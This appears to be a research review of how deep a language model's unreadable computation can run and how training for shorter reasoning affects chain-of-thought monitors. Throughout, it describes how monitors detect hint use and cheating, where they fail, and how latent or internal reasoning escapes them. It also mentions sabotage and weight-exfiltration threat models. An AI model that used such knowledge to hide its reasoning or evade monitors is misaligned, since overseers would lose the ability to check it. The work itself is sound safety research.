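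The total depth is 9. Units in the same layer work in parallel, so doubling the width of both hidden layers would raise the depth only to 11, because each sum would need one more round. Adding a third hidden layer of four units would raise it to 13. If people could read the values in both hidden layers, the opaque serial depth would fall to 4, even though the network would do the same computation.

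### Why 11,662 operations are not 11,662 steps of reasoning

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand upper bounds on the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models. With T tokens of context, the bound for the 1-billion-parameter model is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, or 4,490 at its maximum context length. The bound for the 27-billion-parameter model is 11,662.

Shortening the output reduces the total number of operations a model can perform in sequence, but not the number it can perform between one token and the next. The larger model can perform up to 11,662 between tokens, so its total is at most about 5.8 million if it writes 500 tokens and about 580,000 if it writes 50.

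The bound depends heavily on how depth is counted. Finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable, so researchers use the shallowest one they can construct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gives a depth of 5,728 for the smallest Gemma 3 model, 28% more than their hand calculation. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,954 for the same model. Its gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so several operations can be merged into one. Under that rule, the small example network has a depth of 1 because it has only one input and one output. Depths are therefore useful mainly for comparing models measured in the same way.

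Most of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers inside matrix multiplications, and each addition does much less than a step in a written solution. In the five-object problem, for example, the 26 layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model are enough to track 32 rearrangements in five rounds of merging, using Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. A depth of thousands is therefore enough for roughly five steps of that kind, though a better construction might allow more.

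A trained model may also leave much of its depth unused, which the circuit bound does not account for. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, note that many transformer layers typically contribute little to the prediction. They estimate the depth a model uses by finding the layer where the prediction decoded with the logit lens comes close to the final one, though they call this an imperfect proxy.

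### Recurrent networks and reasoning without words

Comparing architectures is more informative than any single bound, because some designs let information travel much further before it reaches a readable token. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the number of values in each internal state, T the number of tokens, and T_cot the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | Route that nobody can read | Depth grows in proportion to |
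|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Up through the layers, once per token | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | Up through the layers, or across to the next token | (L + T) log D |
| Continuous internal states in place of words | From the top layer back to the bottom at every reasoning step | L · T_cot(log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory kept between queries | Back into the model at every later query | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

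If we ignore the logarithms, a model with 40 layers and 10,000 tokens has a path of about 40 steps as a transformer, 10,040 as a recurrent network, and 400,000 if it passes on internal states for the whole chain.

Meta's COCONUT is an example of the last kind. It feeds the network's final internal state back into the first layer instead of choosing a token, so 1,000 reasoning steps give it 1,000 times the depth of one forward pass. Other designs write text while also passing on internal states. Writing text does not reduce their depth, because the internal states are still passed on. In a model like this, the number of visible tokens would no longer limit the amount of serial computation, and cutting the text might leave most of the computation intact.

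Recurrence does not always add this much. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, usually carries an internal state from token to token, but a program can compute the same result mostly in parallel. Mamba is therefore only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

### One model with two very different depths

For DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, the answer depends almost entirely on what counts as readable. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps, rather than writing one token after another. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a blend of the internal representations of all the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities. People can read the tokens, but they can't read the blends without further work.

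Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated the depth both ways. If the blends count as unreadable, the longest path runs through all 48 steps and has a depth of up to 608,016. That is 28.6 times the figure for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model that Google adapted to make DiffusionGemma. If the blends count as readable, the path ends after each step and the ratio is 1.1. The 28.6 figure is a worst case, because DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would lower the ratio to about ten.

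To find out whether the blends are readable, Engels and colleagues restricted each one to a few tokens. The model scored as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests when they kept only its eight most probable tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3%. On 800 prompts from real users, most of the tokens above 3% were the final token for that position, one from a nearby position, or something similar in meaning. When they kept eight, many were uninterpretable, because the model had often settled on one token and the other seven were arbitrary.

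These results favour the lower figure for DiffusionGemma. They may not carry over to other models, because DiffusionGemma's design pulls the blends towards the representations of real tokens. Engels and colleagues warn that different training could make such states more opaque. Reading each state also doesn't explain how the model got from one to the next, since every token in the block can change at every step and later tokens can influence earlier ones.

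The same paper casts doubt on an earlier conclusion that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are probably shallower. Brown-Cohen and colleagues based that conclusion on a depth of 4,096 for an example mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, both from the same calculator. The bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B, also a mixture-of-experts model, is 21,235, well above the 13,750 that Engels and colleagues report for the larger Gemma 4 31B, which uses all its parameters. The calculator may be counting operations that a better circuit would avoid.

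### A stricter rule, and why it ignores length penalties

Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, wanted a measure that developers could apply before training a model. They count a point in the computation as readable only if it meets three conditions:

- The model learned to produce its output there by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
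- The output contains only tokens whose meanings come from that training, which rules out invented symbols and blends of tokens.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its internal states.

DiffusionGemma fails the second condition, so it counts as deep by this measure. Sheffield and colleagues value the work of Engels and colleagues but doubt that methods for interpreting internal states can fully replace readable text. They also expect these methods to work less well on larger models.

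By design, ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change the measure, even if it includes an aggressive length penalty and makes the chain of thought illegible. Training a model to do several written steps inside one forward pass doesn't change it either, because the pass is no deeper than before. A length penalty could lead a model to do this. The depth therefore limits how much work the penalty can move into the network, but it can't show whether any has moved.

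One way to find out would be to have the model answer without writing out its reasoning, both before and after training with the length penalty. If it solves more problems this way after training, it has probably learned to do more of the reasoning internally. If it solves the same number and its shortened solutions are still correct, the missing tokens were probably redundant.

For a standard transformer with hidden width d and a context of S tokens, the depth by this definition is roughly

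$$L\left(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\right).$$

A model with 40 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 32,768 tokens has a depth of 3,200. Doubling the width adds only 160, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Developers have mostly enlarged models in ways other than adding layers, so depth has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues find that, across open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, depth rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. None of these models that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and this pattern holds, depth will grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years.

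DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3 stand out for their depth. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a repeated normalization step adds 12,200 to the depth, although each instance handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition, since such a step could not hide any reasoning. Kimi-K3's partly recurrent attention also increases its depth, and they regard that increase as real.

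Depth has grown slowly because of design choices, which could change. Vegesna and Dahal, who want much deeper networks, say that leading models still have about 100 layers, as GPT-3 did six years ago, while the amount of reasoning models do when used has grown 10,000-fold. In their experiments, greater depth made training 1.6 times as compute-efficient. They project a factor of 3.1 for the largest models, but they extrapolate from experiments that used about a millionth of the compute.

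### OpenAI's statement about Astra

Depth became a public issue in early September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used "recurrent depth". Such a model, also called a looped transformer, runs the same block of layers several times before it writes a token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, writes that studies have found looping can match a standard transformer with 50% to 90% less computing power. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, as Astra does. Kahn also writes that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer, but that is true only of models that do all their reasoning in internal states.

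Looping need not make a model deeper than usual, since a block of 60 layers that runs twice has about the same depth as 120 separate layers. But developers can easily add more loops. Sheffield and colleagues describe a variant in which different loops share their stored activations. Early loops for a new token could then use what late loops had computed for previous tokens, so the depth would grow with the length of the text.

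Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded on X within hours that the computation graphs of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, have a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes the statement, and Reece's *Astra* (2026) links to the original post and quotes another part of it. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers also said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

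If the statement is accurate, Astra does not pass on internal states through long chains of reasoning, because that would multiply its depth by hundreds or thousands. The statement is less reassuring about smaller increases, since even a doubling represents about three and a half years of growth at 22% a year. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. Pachocki did not say how OpenAI measures depth, and GPT-4's architecture is secret. Sheffield and colleagues recommend comparing secret models with public ones, so that outsiders can check what the ratio means.

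### What models solve with no working

Depth limits what a model could do internally. Researchers test what it actually does by making it answer without writing out any reasoning first. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports such tests on 37 benchmarks. The researchers suppressed Astra's reasoning by combining low reasoning effort with a prompt that asked for answers from recall. In a follow-up experiment with 71,000 samples, this method produced no hidden reasoning tokens.

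| Test, without written working | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of dependent lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and made no mistakes on chains of up to ten lookups, but it still fails most Sudoku and KenKen puzzles. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026) also finds Astra much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at questions that need several linked facts, though still bad at some of them.

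A time horizon combines such results into one number, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that the model completes half the time. The method fits a curve of the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{a}},$$

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and a determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fit gave Astra a horizon of 2.5 hours, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. But Astra had almost perfect scores on many of these tests, so the curve was very flat, with a at about 0.28. That would imply a 27% chance of success on tasks that take a person 96 hours, which is hard to believe for a model that writes no working.

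The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimated horizon to 19 minutes, with a 95% interval from 8 minutes to an hour. One commenter objected that Astra might well solve half of all tasks lasting two to four hours, so the upper end of that interval comes from the assumption, not a test. He preferred to say Astra has no well-defined horizon, but that if it had one, it would probably be above 8 minutes. That seems right, and the individual scores are better evidence of progress. Even GPT-5.5's horizon has a wide interval, from under a minute to 62 minutes.

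*Astra is hard to monitor* also reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, which puts Astra's time horizon at about 30 minutes on mathematics problems when it answers without writing out its working. The institute had little time for testing and warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

Greater depth may explain part of this progress, but probably not most of it. *Astra is hard to monitor* also quotes Pachocki as saying that better pre-training makes models much smarter even when they put no reasoning into words. If so, earlier models were not using all the depth they had, and further training can improve what a model does between tokens without changing its architecture. Removing the same written reasoning would then reduce accuracy by different amounts in different models. On the lookup chains, GPT-5.5 gets 37% wrong when it can't write anything down,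 while Astra loses no accuracy when it is barred from writing out its reasoning.

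## What does shortening do to the monitoring of reasoning?

When a model answers correctly without writing out its reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra did on the lookup chains, no one can check its reasoning by reading it. The checker is often a monitor, a program (usually another language model) that reads a chain of thought and flags signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat or an answer copied from a hint.

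If the missing tokens carried computation, cutting too many of them lowers accuracy, which developers would probably notice because they measure it constantly. To stay accurate, the model must keep the reasoning it needs to reach the answer, and this gives a monitor something useful to read. But some tokens may only disclose why the model chose its answer, as in "The user seems to want B, so I'll go with B." Such a disclosure plays the same role in the reasoning as a caveat does in the answer. If training removes that sentence and the model still answers B, accuracy tests won't detect the loss of evidence.

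### Why hard tasks leave a trace

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give the standard argument for why monitoring should work. A transformer can carry out a long series of dependent steps only by writing some of them down, so its chain of thought serves as working memory. They think that many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights to another computer undetected, would require long planning, so a model would have to write part of the plan where a monitor can read it.

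Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud, as distinct from the propensity to do so. Models often write down reasoning when they don't need to, including remarks like "Let's hack" before they exploit a flaw in a test. A monitor can use such remarks, but the model doesn't have to make them.

The necessity argument guarantees only that some information passes through the text. The model might use words in a way that people can't decode, or write harmless reasoning and do the incriminating part internally. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the worst harms need difficult reasoning. The range of tasks that need written reasoning is shrinking, since Baherwani and colleagues, among others, have shown that leading models can do some reasoning without writing it down. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), current models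 are typically monitorable on tasks that need a chain of thought, but this may not last.

Many tests of monitoring add a hint to a question and look for signs of it in the reasoning. Copying a hint takes almost no computation, so these tests mostly measure how readily a model mentions the hint. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) reports that a monitor missed models that used a directly stated answer, such as 12, but caught them when the hint was a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3.

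This helps explain a result that seems to contradict the necessity argument. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that the reasoning of two small models was harder to monitor on harder tasks. On logic puzzles, for example, their monitorability scores fell as the puzzles got larger. But a hint makes a hard puzzle easy, because a model that can't solve the puzzle can still copy the answer. Xiong and colleagues suspect that their models did so without mentioning it.

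### Monitorability and faithfulness

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. Faithfulness is stricter, because it requires the chain of thought to accurately describe the computation that produced the answer.

Suppose a medical question includes the sentence "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer", and the model switches from C to A. It writes that colleagues favour A and that the patient's rash fits too. A monitor can tell that the colleagues' view mattered, even if the model made up the point about the rash afterwards. The reasoning is monitorable but not fully faithful. Reasoning in a private shorthand could instead be an accurate record that no monitor can read.

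OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- Intervention evaluations change the input, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer.
- Process evaluations use tasks with few valid solutions, such as a problem that requires certain theorems, and test whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations use a property of the output that researchers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and ask the monitor to predict it.

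The usual score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor flags by the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}.$$

Suppose a hint changed the model's answer in 100 cases and had no effect in another 100. A monitor that flags 70 of the affected cases and 10 of the unaffected ones scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, which is the share of affected cases it flags times the share of unaffected cases it doesn't. Flagging everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and tossing a coin scores 0.25. If shortening removes the disclosure from 20 of the 70 correctly flagged cases, so that the monitor no longer flags them, the score falls to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the shorter text also reduces false alarms from 10 to 2, the score is 0.49. Counting only disclosures would leave out this drop in false alarms, which partly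 offsets the loss.

It is also hard to tell which answers a hint changed. If a model picks A in 30 of 100 attempts without the hint and 70 of 100 with it, the hint probably accounts for only about 40 of those 70 answers. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the true positive rate for this. The tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also use one set of responses to find the questions on which an intervention matters, and a fresh set to calculate the score. Using the same responses for both would favour questions on which the effect looked large by chance, much as Hakim's selection of 115 problems favoured chance failures.

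### Longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor

OpenAI found that monitorability rose as its models reasoned for longer. In almost every test, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Monitorability was very low in one test, which measured whether the reasoning reveals that a model is trying to please the user.

The rise with length fits both explanations, because longer reasoning contains more working and more opportunities for disclosure. OpenAI's experiment with follow-up questions is more informative. After a model had answered, the researchers kept its original reasoning in the conversation and asked it something like "Did you use the hint in a meaningful way to choose your answer?" A monitor made better predictions when it could read the model's reasoning about this question, especially when the original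 reasoning effort had been low. Reading only the model's reply helped less.

A model that had not mentioned a hint could often do so when asked, which suggests that its first chain of thought left out something it could have disclosed. But by then the model could see the hint, its reasoning and its answer, so it may have inferred the hint's influence as an outsider would. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

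Monitoring depends on the size of the network as well as the amount of text. A larger network does more computation for each token, so it can do more reasoning that does not appear in the text. OpenAI trained models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and ran each one at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model at high effort could roughly match the capability of a larger one at low effort and was easier to monitor. Choosing the smaller model may require more computing, reduce capability slightly, or both, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The comparison is imprecise because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend.

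Most customers who want to save money do the opposite of this option and keep the strongest model but turn its effort down. OpenAI's data suggest that this makes the model harder to monitor, even where the answers are equally good.

Models that reason at less length are not always harder to monitor. Engels and colleagues ran the publicly released monitorability tests on DiffusionGemma and standard Gemma. DiffusionGemma reasoned less in every test, yet the two were about equally monitorable. Comparisons between models should still account for length, because a wordier model may otherwise look more transparent than it is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash at similar output lengths. In that comparison, Beam scored higher on a test of whether the models were gaming science questions, though the margins of error were wide.

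These comparisons between effort settings and between models don't show what happens when training rewards a model for writing less, because a model at a lower effort setting has not necessarily learned which sentences it can drop without losing reward.

### What a length penalty rewards

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, describe a typical penalty. Their reward is

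$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell - \mu}{s}\right)\right),$$

where ℓ is the response's length, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct responses to the same problem, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, however long it is.

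With α at 0.1, a 7-billion-parameter model's responses to competition problems fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy dropped by only one point. On school arithmetic, it used about half as many tokens with similar accuracy. A developer who looked only at these scores would see no reason to worry, even if the model's disclosures had gotten worse.

The formula also implies that such a penalty would only weakly discourage a short disclosure. With α = 0.4, a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens and a response of average length, deleting a 25-token disclosure raises the reward by about 0.0025, while deleting a 1,000-token re-check raises it by about 0.09. Training compares whole responses whose lengths differ by hundreds of tokens, which easily obscures the effect of one short sentence. The penalty mostly rewards cutting the many long, redundant re-checks that Zhai and Lorup found.

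Arora and Zanette trained on ordinary mathematics problems with no misleading hints and no user to please, so the responses would have contained few disclosures to delete. If a model trained this way discloses less in other situations, it must have carried over a general tendency to leave things out. The risk is greater when a developer penalizes length while training an agent on tasks where it can cheat. The agent may well mention the cheating in its reasoning, and each sentence that does so adds tokens without improving the result. Korbak et al. and OpenAI both list pressure on length as something that could make models harder to monitor.

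### Disclosures after training for brevity

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this with three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, which they trained on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They used three methods:

| Method | How it shortens reasoning |
|---|---|
| ThinkPrune | Cuts off every response at a fixed length, so an unfinished answer earns nothing |
| L1 | States a target length in the prompt and penalizes any departure from it |
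| Group length penalty | Rewards a correct response for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem |

They then gave the models two kinds of misleading input. In some tasks, a user's messages or browsing history revealed what the user wanted to hear. In others, a medical question included a claim that most colleagues or doctors would choose a particular wrong answer. A monitor read only the chain of thought and judged whether the misleading input had influenced the answer.

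The models acknowledged these influences about as often as before, even when their reasoning was much shorter. Monitorability sometimes fell when compression was very heavy. How far it fell depended on how much shorter the reasoning was than the original model's, not on its absolute length. One model could therefore write more than another and still be much harder to monitor.

It helps to compare this with what would happen if someone deleted sentences at random. If a chain of thought discloses a hint once and we delete 70% of its sentences, the disclosure survives 30% of the time. If it discloses the hint k times, the chance that at least one mention survives is

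$$1 - 0.7^{k},$$

which is 66% for three mentions and 83% for five. Such a baseline is important in any study of this kind. A fall in detection after training might mean only that there is less text. If detection falls further than it does after random deletion to the same length, the training has removed disclosures in particular. If it falls less, the model has kept them while cutting other text. The steady rates of acknowledgement in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' models suggest that they mostly kept disclosures, unless the original reasoning repeated them many times.

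These results don't rule out harm from stronger penalties or other training tasks. The models were small, and the training problems gave them no incentive to save tokens by omitting mention of an influence.

### Why faithfulness fell when monitorability did not

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness by how much a chain of thought helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. A second model first sees the original question and answer and predicts what the trained model will say about a similar case. It then predicts again after reading the chain of thought. If its accuracy rises from a₀ to a₁, the score is

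$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}.$$

A rise from 70% to 80% scores one third, because the chain of thought removed a third of the errors.

This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model, method and length target. With L1, Olmo3's reasoning became about 70% shorter and its score dropped from 38.4% to around 21%. But length was not the main cause. The group length penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%. Across the 15 combinations, the change in score correlated more strongly with the change in the model's consistency (how often it gives the same answer when asked again) than with the change in length (0.87 versus 0.46).

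For example, in a task about diabetes, the original Olmo3 model answered yes for every patient whose blood glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. After L1 training with a medium length target, it answered yes for 91% of the diabetic group, about half of those with slightly raised glucose, and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented raised glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer reliably followed that rule. The faithfulness score for this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

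Neither reduced disclosure nor lost computation explains this well. The model still stated its rule, and comparing one glucose value with a threshold does not take many steps. The training seems to have made the model's decisions erratic, so a description of one decision does not help much in predicting the next. Whatever the cause, an overseer who read the model's explanations one at a time could easily have found them convincing.

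### When shorter training makes monitoring easier

A result from Xiong and colleagues seems to contradict OpenAI's. They trained a small DeepSeek model on mathematics with three caps on response length. The average g-mean² was 0.36 with a cap of 4,096 tokens, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192. The largest difference was on code questions, where the score fell from 0.47 with the shortest cap to 0.30 with the longest, although the longer caps gave slightly better task performance.

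OpenAI varied the reasoning effort of models that were already trained. Xiong and colleagues instead changed what the model learned, and they suggest that a generous length cap encourages diffuse and repetitive reasoning, which is harder to monitor. A cap also applies only mild pressure, since it has no effect on responses that already fit within it. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' experiments, the cap-based method shortened reasoning by 42% in Qwen3-8B and 29% in Olmo3 without reducing faithfulness.

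The choice of monitor may explain part of the disagreement. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes between reasoning that omits the relevant information, reasoning that includes it in a form others can't easily understand, and reasoning that states it clearly but that the monitor still gets wrong. Shortening can cause omissions, but it can also reduce the monitor's mistakes, because a disclosure is harder to overlook in a shorter text. Xiong and colleagues mainly used an older-generation 32-billion-parameter model as their monitor. A stronger monitor might find the same disclosure in a long text and so benefit less from shortening.

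Consistency may matter too. Xiong and colleagues found that versions of a model whose responses varied less were usually easier to monitor. On medical questions, the correlation between randomness and monitorability was about −0.82 for the DeepSeek model. Training for brevity might therefore make a model easier to monitor if it makes the responses more consistent, and harder if it makes them more erratic. That would fit both studies, though neither tested it directly.

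*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that adding monitorability as an explicit training goal improved it in several settings, both for models whose monitorability had already declined and for models where it had not. It remains uncertain whether the improvement would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.

### Refusals and admissions of ignorance

Training for brevity can also change caveats in the visible answer, which an overseer may rely on as much as on the reasoning. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models with their shortened versions on 400 harmful requests, on questions the provided text did not answer, and on a general knowledge test in 29 languages.

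| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests | Recognized unanswerable questions | Multilingual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 68.8% | 75.8% | 65.9% |
| Told to be concise | 63.0% | 73.4% | 69.0% |
| Trained with L1 | 58.8% | 79.0% | 68.2% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, original | 21.5% | 51.0% | 26.2% |
| Told to be concise | 21.5% | 48.8% | 23.7% |
| Trained with L1 | 20.3% | 34.6% | 25.7% |

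The L1 version of Qwen3-8B gave about 40 more unsafe responses to the 400 requests, while its multilingual accuracy improved. A developer who tested only accuracy would have considered it the better model. The same method hardly affected the smaller model's safety but made that model much less likely to recognize that a question had no answer.

In Qwen3-8B, refusals and admissions of ignorance changed in opposite directions, although both should have become rarer if brevity simply removed caveats. Any retraining can disturb a model's safety habits, so brevity may not have caused the whole loss of safety. The instruction to be concise involved no retraining and still reduced safe responses by nearly six points, which suggests that brevity contributed. But the same instruction slightly lowered the share of harmful multi-step tasks that Qwen3-8B completed, from 55.5% to 52.0%.

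Zeng and colleagues also trained models to prefer short responses, using a method designed to preserve these behaviours. The method shortened reasoning by 19.3% with much smaller losses. In one model, the share of safe responses rose from 71.5% to 82.2%.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

At the extreme, a model can reason in internal states instead of words, as COCONUT does. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared four versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. One wrote out its reasoning, one answered immediately, and two, called CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in internal states. All four were further trained to exploit hints. Monitors had to detect when a hint had changed the answer.

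The hint always gave the correct answer. If it had been wrong, a monitor could have told from any matching answer that the model had used the hint, without reading the reasoning.

On school mathematics, written reasoning often showed that the model had copied the hint, even when the model didn't admit it. When the hint had changed the answer, the final answer contradicted the last step of the working 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. Working can therefore be evidence even when it contains no disclosure, and a model that skips it removes that evidence too.

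On everyday reasoning questions, the reasoning contradicted the answer less often, because the model could usually write plausible support for whichever option the hint favoured. Only 26% of the hint-driven answers were missing from the reasoning before them, compared with 7% of the others. The monitor's score is the probability that it ranks a random hint-driven answer above a random other one, so 0.5 is chance. That score rose from 0.68 to 0.82 when Ferreira and colleagues created a mismatch by replacing the reasoning behind hint-driven answers with reasoning from unrelated questions.

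They also tested two types of monitor on new sets of questions. One read the visible text, and the other, called a probe, read the network's internal activity as it produced the answer.

| Model | Mathematics, text | Mathematics, probe | Everyday questions, text | Everyday questions, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| No reasoning | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
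| CODI | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the type of task and access to the network's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written or internal. On mathematics, the model that wrote no reasoning was nearly as easy to monitor as the one that did, but the test's design may explain this. Because the hints were always correct, a hint could change the answer only if the model would otherwise have been wrong. A trained monitor could therefore do fairly well by learning which problems are hard for the model, without detecting any use of the hint. This would help little against a model that takes shortcuts on problems it could solve without them.

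Translating internal states back into words had mixed results. On the original mathematics questions, a monitor trained on words recovered with the logit lens did about as well as one that read written reasoning. On everyday questions, the recovered words were mostly unreadable. SIM-CoT's decoder, which was built to turn each state into a reasoning step, produced little more than phrases beginning with "People". Probes also need access to the network's internals, which a company's customers and most outside auditors don't have. They don't always transfer to new material either, and the probe for SIM-CoT did little better than chance on the new everyday questions.
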